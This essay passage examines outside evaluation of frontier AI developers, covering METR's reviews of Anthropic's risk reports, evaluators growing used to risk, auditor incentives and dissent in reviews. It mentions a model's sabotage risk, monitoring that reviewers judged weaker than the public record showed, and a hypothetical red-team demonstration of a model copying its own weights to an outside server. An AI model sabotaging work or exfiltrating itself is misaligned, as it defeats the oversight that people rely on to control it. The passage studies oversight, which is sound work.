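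An example shows why the reasons behind a risk estimate matter. Suppose an insider and an outsider both estimate the risk from today's model at 0.1 percent by multiplying the chance that the model is misaligned by the chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe.

| | Misaligned | Could cause a catastrophe | Risk today | Risk if the second chance rises to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
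| Outsider | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 5% |

The outsider and the insider both put today's risk at 0.1 percent, so a survey that asked only about today's risk would find that they agree. But the outsider's estimate relies on a weakness in current models that each new model is likely to reduce, so she should become much more worried as capabilities grow. If the two had recorded only the number, nobody would notice that their reasons differed until a much stronger model arrived.

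The disagreement does not prove that anyone at Anthropic had grown complacent. METR may demand stronger evidence, and Anthropic's staff may know reassuring things that they left out of the report. Showing that the staff's perception of risk had eroded would require knowing whether the same people would have accepted the same argument two years earlier. Still, the review did what an outside check should do by identifying a conclusion that insiders had treated as better supported than a reader without their history thought it was.

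The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for letting outsiders see the fuller record.

In the assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the more important gap was between the company's private and public wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version estimated a speedup of less than a factor of 2, while the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic still thought its estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low, but someone at the company had noticed that the threshold might be close. METR suggested that Anthropic should have called the figure roughly two, which would have corrected readers' impression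 but probably not changed what staff believed.

Reviews can also improve a company's argument. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then reviewed planned changes that it expected the company to publish.

### How outsiders get used to things

Outside reviewers are also reassured by a lack of incidents. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who reasons this way about each stronger model could gradually come to underestimate the risk, as could the company.

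Embedding evaluators makes their history of exposure more like the staff's, because they sit in the same offices, use the same models and see the same false alarms. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but that comparison is not entirely reassuring. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) describes examiners who deferred to the banks they supervised. One person he interviewed said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Interviews can't show how common this was, but Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, much longer than three weeks.

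A common remedy for overfamiliarity is to rotate staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants and has long limited them to about seven years at one site, so that they stay objective. The rule shows that the regulator worries about familiarity, but it isn't evidence that rotation works. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel before workers found the hole in 2002. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the regulator had rated the operator a good performer, and had therefore inspected less and asked fewer questions. Replacing an inspector doesn't help much if the new one shares the agency's good opinion of the plant.

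Accounting has better data on how long an auditor should stay, but the findings conflict. *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) found lower-quality reports when an audit firm had served a client for two or three years than when it had served for four to eight, and found no decline after nine years or more. But *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery* (Singer and Zhang, 2018) found that audit firms with longer tenure took longer to discover errors. *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (Carey and Simnett, 2006) found that individual audit partners in Australia who had served a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might fail.

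None of these studies assigned auditors at random. A company with messy accounts may change auditors more often, which would make new auditors look worse than they are. The results are compatible with auditors needing time to learn how a client works and individual auditors later becoming too comfortable. American law allows for both by requiring the lead partner to rotate off the audit after five years while letting the firm stay.

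AI companies could do something similar with staggered terms. If each of six evaluators served for 18 months and two were replaced every six months, the team would always include two people in their first six months and two in their last. The newcomers could read each risk report before talking to the others and write down what alarmed them. If they regularly flagged problems that their colleagues had stopped mentioning, and tests confirmed those problems, the company would have evidence that its evaluators were growing used to its models. The 18-month term is a guess, because nobody has measured how quickly evaluators become less alert to problems, and several generations of models can appear in that time.

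### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor can also give a reassuring report without believing it. The best evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), which describes an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to commission environmental audits, but they chose and paid the auditors themselves, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

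The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 factories over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

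Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particulates, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

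Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. They could still recognise pollution, so training or reminders of the danger would not have addressed the problem. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and pay for accuracy, so copying only one of them might achieve much less.

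Incentives also seem to matter when nobody hires the auditor. In many American states, federal and state regulators take turns examining the same banks on a fixed schedule. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Because the schedule decides who examines each bank, the difference can't come from federal examiners visiting worse banks. More banks failed where the gap between the regulators was larger, which suggests that the lenient examiners were missing problems, and not just that the strict ones were overreacting.

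If the six companies that signed the White House agreement choose and pay their own auditors, they will recreate the main features of Gujarat's old system. An industry fund could pay the auditors instead, and a separate body could assign them. Barkett and colleagues recommend evaluators who do not depend on developers for access or funding. They point to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the aviation regulator and the industry and publishes its findings in full.

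Repeat measurements are harder to use for AI. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions with a probe, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for a model's intentions. Where a correct answer exists, a company could plant known faults in the records that evaluators review, or ask a second team to rerun a random sample of tests. These checks would show how carefully evaluators work, but not whether their overall judgement of catastrophic risk was right.

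### Knowledge, alarm and dependence

The first doubt about outside evaluation is that outsiders may not know enough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment of research acceleration took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR's central estimate was about twice the earlier rate, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. More access would not have removed all of this uncertainty, since Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

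Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If the methods are weak, an outsider's approval may reassure people more than it should. She would rather have companies publish the evidence itself, so that many researchers can argue about what it means and standards can develop. This is a strong objection to treating an audit as a certificate of safety but a weaker one to outside review in general, since METR's October review was useful where it explained what Anthropic's methods could not show.

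Relying on outside evaluators could also replace one bias with another, because people who choose to evaluate AI risk may be more alarmed than average. This is probably true to some extent, given how self-selection affects surveys of AI experts. But METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that current risks were low, which one would not expect from an organisation biased towards alarm. Raising more alarms also doesn't make an evaluator more skilled. Suppose 10 of the 200 incidents in a company's records are serious. An evaluator who flags 100 at random will catch about 5 of the serious ones, while an evaluator who flags only 20 and catches 8 is more useful. Companies should therefore judge evaluators by what they find, including how many false alarms they raise.

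Dependence on the company is the most serious of these problems. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, lacks real independence and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that rules for financial auditors would treat many such relationships as conflicts of interest.

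METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. Working without a fee removes one of the pressures on the auditors in Gujarat but leaves the fear of losing access, which may matter more than a fee to an organisation whose work depends on it. Working with several developers could reduce this fear. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. If one company shut out an evaluator, the evaluator could continue at the other three and say publicly what had happened. But METR still needed each company's approval to disclose that company's non-public information.

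### Assigned and genuine dissent

A company that cannot find independent outsiders might ask an employee to play devil's advocate and argue against each release. This is cheap and requires no security clearance. In a 1990 meta-analysis of decision-making experiments, Charles Schwenk found that people did better with a devil's advocate than with a single expert's recommendation.

Genuine disagreement seems to work better still. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups, everyone initially preferred the same option, and in others one member preferred a different one. The researchers also told some groups to use a devil's advocate. Groups tended to look for information that supported what they already believed. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate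 did, partly because it made people less confident.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) likewise found that groups produced more and better solutions with a sincere dissenter than with someone playing the part. Colleagues can dismiss a role-player's objections because they know she has to make them. It is harder to dismiss a sincere dissenter, who might be right and keeps objecting after the exercise is over. These were short experiments with no catastrophe at stake, so the size of the difference may not carry over to a company's release reviews.

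A red team is also playing an assigned role, but it can produce demonstrations as well as arguments. If a red team shows that it can get a model to copy its own weights to an outside server, it doesn't matter whether its members were sincerely worried beforehand. The shuttle's software testers had the same advantage, because a programmer could not dismiss an error that anyone could reproduce. Assigned opposition should therefore work best for failures that someone can demonstrate. A red team may have only arguments on questions such as whether a model that looks aligned would stay aligned once it became much more capable, and it will then matter more whether the people making those arguments believe them.

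Frontier developers already employ many people who believe outside evaluators' warnings. Before a release, a company could ask its staff for anonymous estimates of the risk. It could then give the most worried employee willing to take part a week with full access to the evidence, and a place in the final review. The other reviewers would have to answer her objections in writing. An embedded evaluator could read the objections and answers, and check at the next release whether the company had started giving the same answers with less evidence.
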